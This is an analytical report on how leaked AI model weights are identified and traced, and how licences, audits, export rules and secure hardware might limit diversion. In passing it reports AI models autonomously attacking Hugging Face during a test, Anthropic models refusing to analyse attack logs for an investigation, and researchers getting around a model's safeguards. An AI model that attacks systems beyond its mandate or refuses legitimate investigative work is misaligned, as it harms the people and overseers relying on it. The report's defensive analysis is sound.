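NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that generates stories and anime-style pictures. In October 2022, days after launching its picture generator, the company announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. Source code and model weights were soon circulating over BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

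The source code that came with the weights left little doubt about what they were. Users also checked their copies by requesting a picture of the anime character Asuka with fixed settings and comparing it with the official service's version. An image generator produces almost exactly the same picture when the weights, request, settings and random seed are the same, so the comparison worked as a query fingerprint even though nobody had planted one.

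NovelAI investigated its own breach and found where the weights were stolen, or at least which systems were involved. It doesn't appear to have publicly named the intruder. A watermark in the weights would have added little, because the thief took the files from NovelAI itself and not from a customer. Other developers merged the leaked weights into their own anime models, while NovelAI stayed in business and trained newer models.

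Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA by sharing the weights with researchers. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 and let researchers apply for access. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's own download instructions on GitHub, saying this would save bandwidth.

The leaked files were again easy to identify, since anyone with an approved copy could compare the two. But Meta never publicly named a recipient as the source. If every approved researcher received the same files, as seems likely, no one could tell from the weights whose copy had leaked. Meta's download logs could have listed everyone who had the files by early March, but that was probably far too many people to investigate. A separate mark for each recipient would have helped more here than in any other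 known case.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. The following month, Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### Mistral's watermarked copy

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. Testers noticed that it was unusually capable and its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as a paid service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. Nasery and colleagues use the case as their example of a leaked proprietary model.

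Mensch didn't say whether each customer's copy had its own watermark, or whether Mistral had used the watermark to find the employee. The employee may have confessed. Mensch mentioned only a few selected customers, so asking each of them might have been quicker than checking the weights for a watermark.

The leak had mild consequences. Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mistral did not publicly name the customer or the employee, so outsiders can't check its account of where the leak occurred.

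### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In May 2024 a small American team released Llama3-V, a model that could answer questions about pictures. Within days, users pointed out that its code and configuration closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers then tested both models on ancient Chinese characters from bamboo slips, using unpublished scans they had made and labelled themselves. Llama3-V could read many of the characters and made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's on others.

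Nasery and colleagues credit this kind of public question-and-answer scrutiny with getting the model withdrawn. MiniCPM's developers had taught their model to read the slips because they wanted it to have that skill, which turned out to be an excellent fingerprint. An unrelated model could hardly have learned the characters from public data, and shared mistakes are even less likely to be a coincidence than shared successes.

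As in the dispute over Huawei's Pangu, there was no point of loss to find, because the original weights were already public.

### No confirmed theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Several incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere were reported as leaks or hacks, but they involved something other than weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, but Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's weights were not exposed. In April, according to Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos and could use the model, but they did not have its weights.

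The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no thefts occurred. A developer may not know that someone has copied its weights, and if it does know, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has proposed requiring developers to report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days. Under such a rule, the agency would hear of a theft even if the public did not.

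### Was "numbat" a stolen checkpoint?

In November 2026 an account on Hugging Face claimed to be publishing Anthropic's next model before Anthropic had finished training it. *numbat*, by burner22, described a model with about 14 trillion weights, split into 772 files that total 7.72 terabytes. The uploader called it a checkpoint (a copy that developers save during training) from about 93 per cent of the way through the run. Observers disputed this, and the page's "Why believe this?" section gives little reason to think they are wrong.

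The uploader's first argument is the name, numbat, which a comment in the leaked Claude Code files used for an unreleased model. But anyone who read those files could have learned the name, so knowing it doesn't show access to Anthropic's servers. The uploader also argued that the design is what one would expect of such a model, but a good forgery would have the expected design too.

The remaining arguments concern internal consistency. According to burner22, the compressed numbers decode correctly and the file sizes agree with the index. Random numbers run through the same compression software would pass the same checks. The upload also included a training log and test scores, but a forger can write both in a text editor.

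The file format probably explains why Hugging Face displayed 6.8 trillion weights, less than half of what the uploader claimed. The format packs two four-bit weights into each byte, so a counter that treats each byte as one weight would show about 7 trillion for a model with 14 trillion.

The size of the upload also proves very little. Hugging Face counts weights from the descriptions at the start of each file and never reads the data, according to the creator of *vacuum-16t*, an empty model that appears to have 16.5 trillion weights. File size can be just as misleading, because Hugging Face stores repeated data once. In *Spam*, a complaint about wasted storage on Hugging Face, the creator of a model made entirely of zeros replied to Anuragog311 that files apparently totalling nearly 10 terabytes took up only 28 megabytes.

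An outsider with the files could learn much more by testing them in this order:

1. Check that the files contain varied data and not zeros or repeated blocks.
2. Check whether the numbers come from training. The table that represents each token is a good place to start, because training gives related words similar numbers.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text that its makers could not have seen. The uploader listed a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which is 2¹⁷, so a model that guessed at random would need 17 bits to encode each token. A good language model needs around three.
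4. Compare the weights with those of public models, in case someone has enlarged or relabelled one of them.

The third test is less expensive if the tester loads part of the model at a time. burner22 estimated that holding all the weights at once would take about 85 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which few outsiders have. With disks that read five gigabytes per second, one pass through all the weights would take about 26 minutes, and the tester could process thousands of tokens in that pass. This would be too slow for a chatbot but fast enough to tell a trained model from noise.

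If numbat passed all four tests, it would be a real, unpublished and very expensive model that few organisations could have made. Only Anthropic could then confirm that the model was its own.

By early December nobody appears to have published a test that settled the question, and Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied that the model was its own. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that he also said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had happened. That is mild evidence against a real leak, since losing a nearly finished model would have been an obvious reason to delay. But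 Amodei was explaining a schedule and did not mention numbat.

On this evidence, the upload seems more likely to be counterfeit than genuine. An outsider could have obtained everything the uploader offered as proof, and someone who had the model could have posted a few pages of output that no public model could match.

### What an owner can confirm without giving secrets away

Anthropic could probably check within minutes whether the upload is genuine. The uploader described a model with 114 layers and 1,224 "experts", the component networks of a mixture-of-experts model. An engineer could compare these figures with the real design and, if they matched, compare the weights.

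Deciding what to tell the public is harder. An owner who confirms a leak tells every rival that the published design is genuine and gives people a reason to download the file before it disappears. Even a denial can reveal something if the owner explains it, because "our model doesn't have 114 layers" narrows down the real number. The safest denial is to say only that the file doesn't come from the owner's models.

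But if a company denies every fake and declines to comment on real leaks, people can infer from its silence that a leak is real. To avoid this, it would have to decline to comment on fakes too, and accept that some people will believe them. Governments often do the same when somebody publishes what looks like a classified document.

The owner could also let an independent expert compare the files in private and publish only a yes or no. Or it could use a cryptographic proof, like the one Zeng and colleagues devised for HuRef, to show how similar its secret model is to the uploaded one. Either method protects the owner's weights, but a positive answer would still confirm the leaked file as genuine, along with everything the uploader had said about its design.

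A hash would be of limited use in checking whether numbat is genuine. If the owner had published a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, an exact match would prove that a leaked file was genuine, but a mismatch would prove almost nothing, because changing a single bit changes the hash. The uploader described numbat as a compressed copy that Anthropic's evaluation team had made for testing, so it would not match the original checkpoint's hash even if the story were true.

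### What takedowns achieve

Owners who want a file removed usually rely on copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), a host that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from liability for its users' infringement. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub such a notice about a program that downloaded the LLaMA weights. GitHub removed the program, but the weights remained available over BitTorrent, where there was no host to notify.

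It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights, because copyright protects human authorship and training sets the weights' values automatically. Hosts tend to comply with takedown notices anyway, because refusing exposes them to a lawsuit. But if an uploader contests a notice, the owner could have to sue to keep the file from being restored.

A takedown notice from Anthropic would also have given readers good reason to think the numbat files were real. The sender has to identify the copyrighted work and affirm, under penalty of perjury, that it acts for the owner, and GitHub publishes the notices it receives. Anthropic might therefore have had reason not to send one even if the files were real, so the lack of a public notice doesn't show that they were fake.

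The speed of a takedown matters more than its legal form. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face reached about 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to MEXC's *Counterfeit Privacy Filter model reached top trending before takedown* (2026). The fake model installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. A takedown that late protects only later visitors. In the numbat case, burner22 openly invited people to republish the files elsewhere.

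Takedowns can also destroy evidence. If a library deletes the files, account details and upload logs, the owner may lose its best chance of reading a mark or identifying the uploader. A library should therefore block public access first and keep a sealed copy.

### Who could act as field investigators

Arms investigators do fieldwork at depots and on battlefields. Nobody appears to do the equivalent for model weights as a regular job, although several kinds of organisation could do part of it.

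**Model libraries** are in the best position to find publicly posted leaks. Hugging Face knows which account uploaded a file, when it was uploaded and from what network address, and it already stores hashes of large files. It could check new uploads against the hashes of known leaks and compare weights to identify altered versions. But a library can check only for what owners tell it to look for, and few owners would give an outside company the fingerprint of an unreleased model.

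After an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, the evidence was split between the model library, which had the logs but did not know who the attacker was, and the developer OpenAI, which did. Hugging Face detected the attack and reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried it out. *Hugging Face Said Last Week It Was Attacked* (Pearl, 2026) recounts that five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it during a test. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* (James, 2026) describes a reported delay of ten days before OpenAI told Hugging Face.

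In the same incident, Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, presumably because the logs looked like hacking material, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Anyone who plans to use AI to investigate leaks needs to arrange in advance for a model that will analyse such material.

**Cloud hosts** could find stolen models that nobody has published. A very large model needs dozens of specialised chips, and the companies that rent them out know who their customers are. But they don't normally look at what customers run, and customers would object if they did. A host could compare file hashes without a person reading anything, but the thief could defeat that check by altering the file slightly. Hosts are therefore more useful for answering questions about a named suspect than for searching all their customers.

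**Independent researchers** identified miqu and Llama3-V, or at least raised the alarm. They are numerous and curious, and can question a public model without permission, but many lack the equipment to investigate further. In *Chunjiang-Intelligence/DeepSeek-v4-Fable model is this legit?*, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum doubted an upload that supposedly combined a DeepSeek model with answers from Anthropic's Fable, but could not run the 299 gigabytes of files. Researchers also take a legal risk if they download a stolen model to examine it, because they then possess stolen material. An agreement between libraries, owners and a few trusted laboratories could let researchers examine sealed copies.

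**Security agencies** have powers that the others lack. Police can get a court order for an uploader's account records, and intelligence services may learn from their own sources that a foreign laboratory has another company's weights. But agencies will often keep such findings secret to protect the source, and they may not want to expose a theft by their own government or an ally. An equivalent of Conflict Armament Research for models would need the same independence from governments and much more computing power.

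### What a record of a found model should contain

Whoever finds a suspicious model should record enough for its owner to trace it later, even if the upload is gone by then. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) is a useful smaller-scale example. It describes a dangerous file on Hugging Face and gives the date, the library, the exact account and file names, what the file did when Ali loaded it, and whether the public could still download it.

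A record of a possible leak needs some further items:

| What to save | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| A hash of every file | That nobody has altered the evidence, and whether identical copies exist elsewhere |
| File names, sizes, configuration and numerical format | Which version it is, and so which holders could have had it |
| The time of the upload and of the recording, with time zones | Which access logs the owner should search first |
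| The web address, account name and any message from the uploader | Whom to ask for account records |
| Exact test questions, settings and complete answers, including failures | Whether another tester gets the same result |
| A sealed copy of all the weights | Whether the file carries a mark, and whose |

The numerical format of leaked weights can help identify their source. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed version, so a customer that had received only the full version would have been a less likely source, though still a possible one, since anyone can compress a file. If numbat were genuine and the uploader's account were true, its format would point to people with access to the evaluation team's copies.

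Investigators should open the files on an isolated computer. The files in Ali's report ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Newer formats such as safetensors, which numbat used, hold only numbers and can't do this by themselves. But burner22 also supplied code to load the model and an instruction telling the computer to trust it. An investigator can read the numbers with ordinary software without running the uploader's code.

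If a tester can query the suspect model only through a service and has no weight file to examine, the transcripts are almost the only evidence. They should include the account the tester used, the model's advertised name and version, and answers to the same questions from several unrelated models on the same day. The operator can change the model at any time, so a tester who returns a week later may be testing a different one.

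### Leaks that no one can document

These methods can document only models that someone has published or offered as a service. Every confirmed case here became known because the person who took or copied the model wanted others to use it. A state that steals weights to help its own engineers, or a company that uses them to check its research, has no reason to upload them. The known cases therefore can't show how common theft is, and they probably overrepresent careless employees and enthusiasts.

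A stolen model can run for years in a closed building with only its results leaving, whereas armies eventually use their secret weapons, and opponents capture some or collect the fragments. If a laboratory used a stolen model to write code or plan experiments, investigators could seldom tell from the finished work which model had helped. They would need a defector, an intercepted message or access to the building's computers to get the file, and without the file even the best mark can't help.

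## Can licences and audits do for models what end-use checks do for arms?

A model's owner can do little about a stranger who steals the weights and runs them in a closed building. It has more influence over the companies and agencies it chooses to give a copy to, because it can set conditions before delivering the file. Governments that export arms do the same when they require a buyer to sign an end-user certificate and accept inspections.

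Good licence terms can make a leak less likely and easier to trace, and inspectors can check whether the holder follows them. But seeing a file of weights doesn't tell an inspector whether other copies exist, so it can't rule out diversion the way seeing a rifle can. The most promising responses try to keep the holder from ever having a copy that works elsewhere.

### What a licence for weights can require

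A licence can limit how many people could leak the model weights, and it can require the holder to keep the evidence an investigator would later need.

| Term | What the holder agrees to | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Named users and sites | Only listed people may read the file, on listed machines | Access permissions and server locations |
| No onward transfer | No copies for contractors, affiliates or buyers without consent | Contracts and delivery records |
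| Logs | A record of everyone who reads or moves the file | Gaps and unusually large transfers |
| Marked copies | To use only the copy prepared for that holder or site | Whether the mark matches the owner's register |
| Breach reports | To tell the owner of a suspected loss by a deadline | Whether the logs contain incidents that nobody reported |
| Inspection | To admit the owner or a neutral auditor | Whether staff follow the other terms |
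| Deletion | To erase the file when the licence ends | Whether the listed machines still hold it |

The licence terms depend on one another. A mark in a leaked copy may lead the owner to a hospital, but if the licence lets the hospital delete its logs after 90 days and the copy surfaces a year later, the owner probably can't trace it any further.

Licensees could adopt an existing procedure, the technology control plan. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how defence contractors and chip makers use these plans to document who may access export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Under US guidance, such a plan should cover physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. The article recommends that AI developers use these plans for their own staff.

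### Published licences and their enforcement

Most published licences for weights contain few of these terms, because their purpose is to let people spread the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets users copy, alter and redistribute the weights, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission. If Meta ends the licence because of a breach, the user must delete the weights, but the licence gives Meta no right to inspect the user's computers.

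The licence that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 gives the developer the right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise" if the user breaks the terms. But once downloaded, the weights run without contacting anyone, so the developer has no practical way to do this.

Meta's licence for the original LLaMA was closer to an end-user certificate, because it was non-transferable and covered only non-commercial research. When the weights leaked, the licence entitled Meta to complain about whoever had passed them on, but didn't help Meta identify the leaker.

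Companies rarely publish the contracts they negotiate for model copies kept on a customer's premises. Mistral's leaked model is one of the few cases that offers any evidence of how such arrangements work in practice. In public, the company asked the uploader only for credit.

There is little public evidence that courts enforce such licences, and Gloaguen and colleagues noted the lack of a precedent. A contract also binds only the parties that accepted it. To act against a stranger who downloaded a leaked file, the owner would have to rely on copyright, which may not cover weights, or on trade-secret law, which becomes harder to use once the file has spread widely online.

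### What software audits achieve

Business software companies have used audit rights for decades. Microsoft's standard volume-licensing terms let it check a customer's use on 30 days' notice. If 5 per cent or more of that use is unlicensed, the customer must pay for the audit and buy the missing licences at 125 per cent of the normal price.

These terms suit customers that have installed too many copies by mistake. Hundreds of installations leave traces in a company's IT records, and few managers would try to erase them all. Someone who had secretly copied a model would have a month to hide a single file. An audit of weights would need much shorter notice, or logs that the holder couldn't alter.

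Audits can also be expensive and contentious. The confectionery company Mars sued Oracle in 2015 over the scope of an audit, saying it had already handed over 233,089 pages of documents. Oracle wanted information about servers that Mars said did not run Oracle software. The companies ended the case within months. A licence for weights should therefore specify which machines and records an auditor may examine. A hospital or a defence laboratory will probably insist on a neutral auditor, because it can't let a software company's staff read its files.

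A dispute between the German company Bitmanagement and the US Navy shows what can happen when a licensee doesn't monitor its use of software. The Navy installed Bitmanagement's 3D graphics software on more than 400,000 computers, on the understanding that a tracking program would limit how many people used it at once, but the tracking did not work as intended. In 2021 a federal appeals court held the Navy liable for infringement because it had failed to monitor use. A lower court then awarded Bitmanagement $154,400, a tiny fraction of what it had sought, based largely on how many people had probably used the software.

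That is a reasonable way to compensate a company for lost sales, but it would be a poor remedy for leaked weights, because one unused copy on the wrong computer can do as much damage as thousands. A software company can also fix most breaches by selling the customer more licences, while the owner of leaked weights has nothing comparable to sell.

### The US rule on model weights

The US government wrote detailed terms for holding model weights in January 2025, then abandoned them. The terms were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with exports of AI chips. The rule's control on weights covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

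AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the rule, shows that exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries could have received the weights without an individual licence if they kept them in a facility that met the rule's security standards and was outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department would normally have refused applications to send weights to anyone else. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled American chips.

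The security standards contained several of the terms that an owner might want in a licence:

- The holder had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.
- It had to log use of its systems, vet people with unescorted access and run a programme against insider threats.
- An accredited outside assessor had to confirm each year that the facility met the basic security requirements.
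- The holder had to work out how much data each interface needed to send out, and cap the rate at that level.
- If the weights could leave through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the interface had to be a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API.

Under the six-month test, most large services would have needed the reviewed API. A file of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, would take six months to leave at about 100 kilobytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 25,000 tokens per second, which a popular service could easily exceed. For an interface that only a few engineers use, a low cap would give the holder weeks or months to notice a theft.

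The standards did not require a separate mark in each copy, so an investigator with a leaked file might not have known which holder's logs to search, even if every holder had kept excellent ones.

The compute threshold was also a poor guide to which models mattered. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The rule would not have controlled those models' weights, however capable they were. The threshold could also rise with the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. This exemption was sensible, because controlling a model weaker than one anybody can download achieves little, but it would have made the control depend on what other developers chose to publish.

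Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year later, found that the rule was still formally in effect and that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

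In February 2026, Commerce submitted a rule for White House review that would have rescinded parts of the old one, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal came on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule removed most of the old one, including the control-list entry for weights, while tightening controls on remote access to advanced chips. Since the terms for holding weights never came into use, nobody knows how well companies would have followed them or what inspectors would have found.

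### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that after the release, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

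On 12 June, Commerce told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a power to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users.

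The order applied the terms of arms diversion to a case in which no file had moved. Treating access to a hosted model as an export was new. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce had long held that access to hosted software was not an export, provided that foreign users could not download the software or receive its code. Mayer Brown points out that a bill before Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked that authority. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

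Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners. His letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, listed the approved organisations in an annex and covered their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the requirements, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 remained restricted.

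Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to look for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic's own list includes early government access for testing and rapid reports of serious ways around its safeguards. It does not include marked copies or inspections of partners, which would have had little use while the partners were using a hosted service.

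As of early December 2026, the US control list has no separate entry for weights, and Commerce has not reimposed the licence requirement for the two Anthropic models. Other export controls, such as those on military-intelligence users, still apply, and Commerce could send another company a similar letter. HSF Kramer observes that Commerce increasingly relies on such company-specific letters, which make the requirements more volatile. Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which it would need to obey a similar order without blocking all users.

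The order took effect within hours because the models ran on servers where Anthropic could switch them off. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that earlier in June about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the partner programme. If those firms had held the weights themselves, Anthropic could have told them to stop using the model but would have had to trust them to comply.

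It is less clear that the shutdown prevented any harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including a smaller Claude model, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, and describes this as a response. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the shutdown changed at most the timing or the advertising. The paper's broader point is still plausible. A developer that attaches strict conditions to its weights has to compete with others that attach almost none.

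### The Mythos access breach

Anthropic restricted an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 trusted companies. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private Discord group gained access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

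The group was reportedly still using the model when the story appeared later that month. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". If that report is right, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and the 40 partners may all have kept to their terms. A licence that bound only the partners would not have covered that supplier. An outsider could also use information from one company's breach to find another company's system, and audits could miss this because neither company's auditor would normally examine both.

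The breach gave the group use of the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access and examine its own logs. It could have done neither if the group had stolen the weights. The restrictions failed on the first day, even though this was a fairly easy test of them.

David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access at the partner companies and that a leak was bound to happen. Rough arithmetic supports the general point. If 2,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of passing it on in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent. With 10,000 people it is 63 per cent. A licence that limits access to 20 named people would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent, but it would do nothing about intruders.

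### Why an inspector cannot rule out a second copy

If a government licenses 40 rifles to a foreign police force and an inspector later finds all 40 in the armoury, with the right serial numbers, none of them can be anywhere else at that moment. The inspector has checked directly for diversion without searching the rest of the country.

Suppose a developer licenses weights to a company for use on four servers. An inspector finds the right file on each, with the right mark and an intact access log. The company could still have made a fifth copy without changing any of the four. To rule that out, the inspector would have to search every device the company could have used, including undeclared ones.

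Inspecting a random sample of a company's drives would probably miss an extra copy of the weights. If the company has 1,000 drives and one holds the copy, an inspector who examines 100 at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing that drive. Examining all 1,000 would find a readable copy there, but not one on a drive in an employee's home. An encrypted copy could also be impossible to recognise without its key.

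An auditor also can't verify that a holder has deleted every copy of the weights. The auditor can watch the holder erase them and confirm that those drives no longer contain them, but backups may still exist, sometimes because an administrator set them up years earlier and forgot. A signed certificate of deletion gives the owner somebody to hold responsible if a copy appears, but the owner still has to rely on the signer's word about any drives the auditor didn't see.

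Inspections can still reveal a lot about whether anyone had the opportunity to copy the weights. Swiss inspectors in Jordan learned something from weapons they couldn't find, and an auditor can learn from a missing month of logs or an administrator account that nobody recognises. A second copy is less likely if the weights have only ever been on machines with no route for data to leave and few authorised users. The evidence is best if monitoring began before the weights arrived, because one unrecorded hour at the start is long enough to copy them.

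### Secure hardware and proof of what is running

An owner would not need to count copies if none of them worked outside approved machines. Confidential computing aims at this by keeping the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Even the administrators of the server should be unable to read them there. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
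2. When the customer's server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that the chip maker built in.
3. The owner's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
4. If they match, the service sends the decryption key to the protected part of the processor.

Steps 2 and 3 are called remote attestation. They give the owner evidence about which program is running on a machine it can't visit. If somebody changes the program to write the weights to a disk, its hash changes and the owner withholds the key. The customer can copy the encrypted file freely, since the copies are useless without the key.

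In April 2025, Google and Nvidia announced that customers could run Google's Gemini models on their own premises, using Nvidia processors with confidential computing. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among AI security priorities, protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for a company that sells such audits, although the ranking came from the experts.

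The main weakness is that a customer with the model on its premises has physical access to the machine running it. Confidential computing was designed largely to protect data from other software and from a cloud company's remote administrators. In 2025 several university teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections on widely used processors. The model's owner could respond with tamper-resistant cases, seals and surprise visits. Inspectors would then be checking a physical object, which arms inspectors are good at, but they might arrive only after somebody had extracted the weights.

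Attestation uses a matching hash to confirm that the approved program started, but that program may contain a flaw that lets the weights leak. It also doesn't identify who is querying the model, so a licensee could rent its sealed machine to an unauthorised user without breaking any encryption.

### Keys that expire

The owner can make the decryption key expire, so the customer's machine has to request a new one. This works somewhat like a regular end-use check, because a machine that has moved into the wrong hands or failed its attestation will eventually stop running the model. If the owner revokes a licence at a random point in a 30-day key's life, the customer could keep using the model for 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-hour key would shorten the delay, but an outage at the owner's key service could then stop a hospital's model within the hour.

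Some of the most sensitive customers can't use frequent renewals. The supercomputer Venado, which received the weights of OpenAI's o3, is on a classified network. A machine on such a network can't simply contact a company's key server, so someone would have to bring new keys by hand or the owner would have to accept a long expiry period.

Expiry also protects only weights that have remained inside the secure hardware. A readable copy that a thief has extracted will keep working after every key has expired. The machine needs a trustworthy clock too, or its operator could extend an old key's life by setting back the date.

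### Models locked to a secret

A lock can also be part of the model itself. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, describe a way to make an image model work badly unless each picture contains a small secret patch. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. The owner adds a "detector" to the model, with weights that point in a random direction.
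2. The owner searches for a patch of pixels that makes the detector respond strongly.
3. The owner adds random numbers to the scores from which the model chooses its answer, which ruins its performance.
4. The owner connects the detector so that its signal cancels those numbers.

The customer then adds the patch to the corner of every picture. Ordinary pictures should almost never open the lock, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular picture's features. A detector that covers three by three positions in 256 channels has 2,304 weights, so the cosine similarity between its random direction and a fixed one would typically be about 0.02, where 1 means they point the same way. Sutton and colleagues also prove limits on how often the detector can respond by accident.

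The method needs no retraining, so an owner could give each customer a different lock on the same base model. If a model and its patch leaked together, the patch would also help identify which customer's copy had leaked. Unlike a decryption key, the lock stays in the weights after they leave the secure hardware.

But the customer needs the patch to use the model, and an employee who can copy the weights can probably copy the patch too. The lock therefore protects mainly against outsiders who obtain only the weights. The mathematical guarantees cover accidental unlocking, but not deliberate unlocking by a skilled person who studies and alters the model. Sutton and colleagues suggest that combining several detectors would make deliberate unlocking much harder, but they demonstrate only the basic lock, and only on vision models. A language model would need a different kind of trigger, such as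 a secret piece of text, which might appear in users' logs.

### The drones that would not fly in Iraq and Syria

A manufacturer has already used software to restrict a product after selling it. In 2017 the Chinese company DJI, the leading maker of consumer drones, added large parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones after Islamic State began using small commercial drones to drop explosives. A DJI drone compares its satellite position with a list of restricted areas and will not take off inside one, so DJI could block flights by updating the list, without knowing who owned each drone or how it had reached Iraq or Syria.

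The block worked only if the drone had the new list and an accurate position, and fighters could avoid it by using other makers' drones or building their own. It applied equally to Islamic State and to the journalists and Iraqi forces who flew the same drones. There are no good public figures on how many attacks it prevented.

DJI's drones came with DJI software controlling the motors, an advantage that an owner of model weights usually lacks. Weights in an ordinary file are only numbers, so whoever holds them chooses the software that runs them. An owner who delivers the model in sealed hardware with expiring keys regains some of the control DJI had, and could in principle make the machine stop if it left an approved building.

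Sealing the model also gives the owner the same power DJI has to shut out legitimate users. A hospital that depends on the model for diagnosis would want the licence to state who can order a shutdown, how much warning it would get and whether it could keep the machine running during a dispute. Those terms protect the customer, but advance warning also gives a dishonest holder more time to use the model.

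## Would the prospect of being traced deter a thief?

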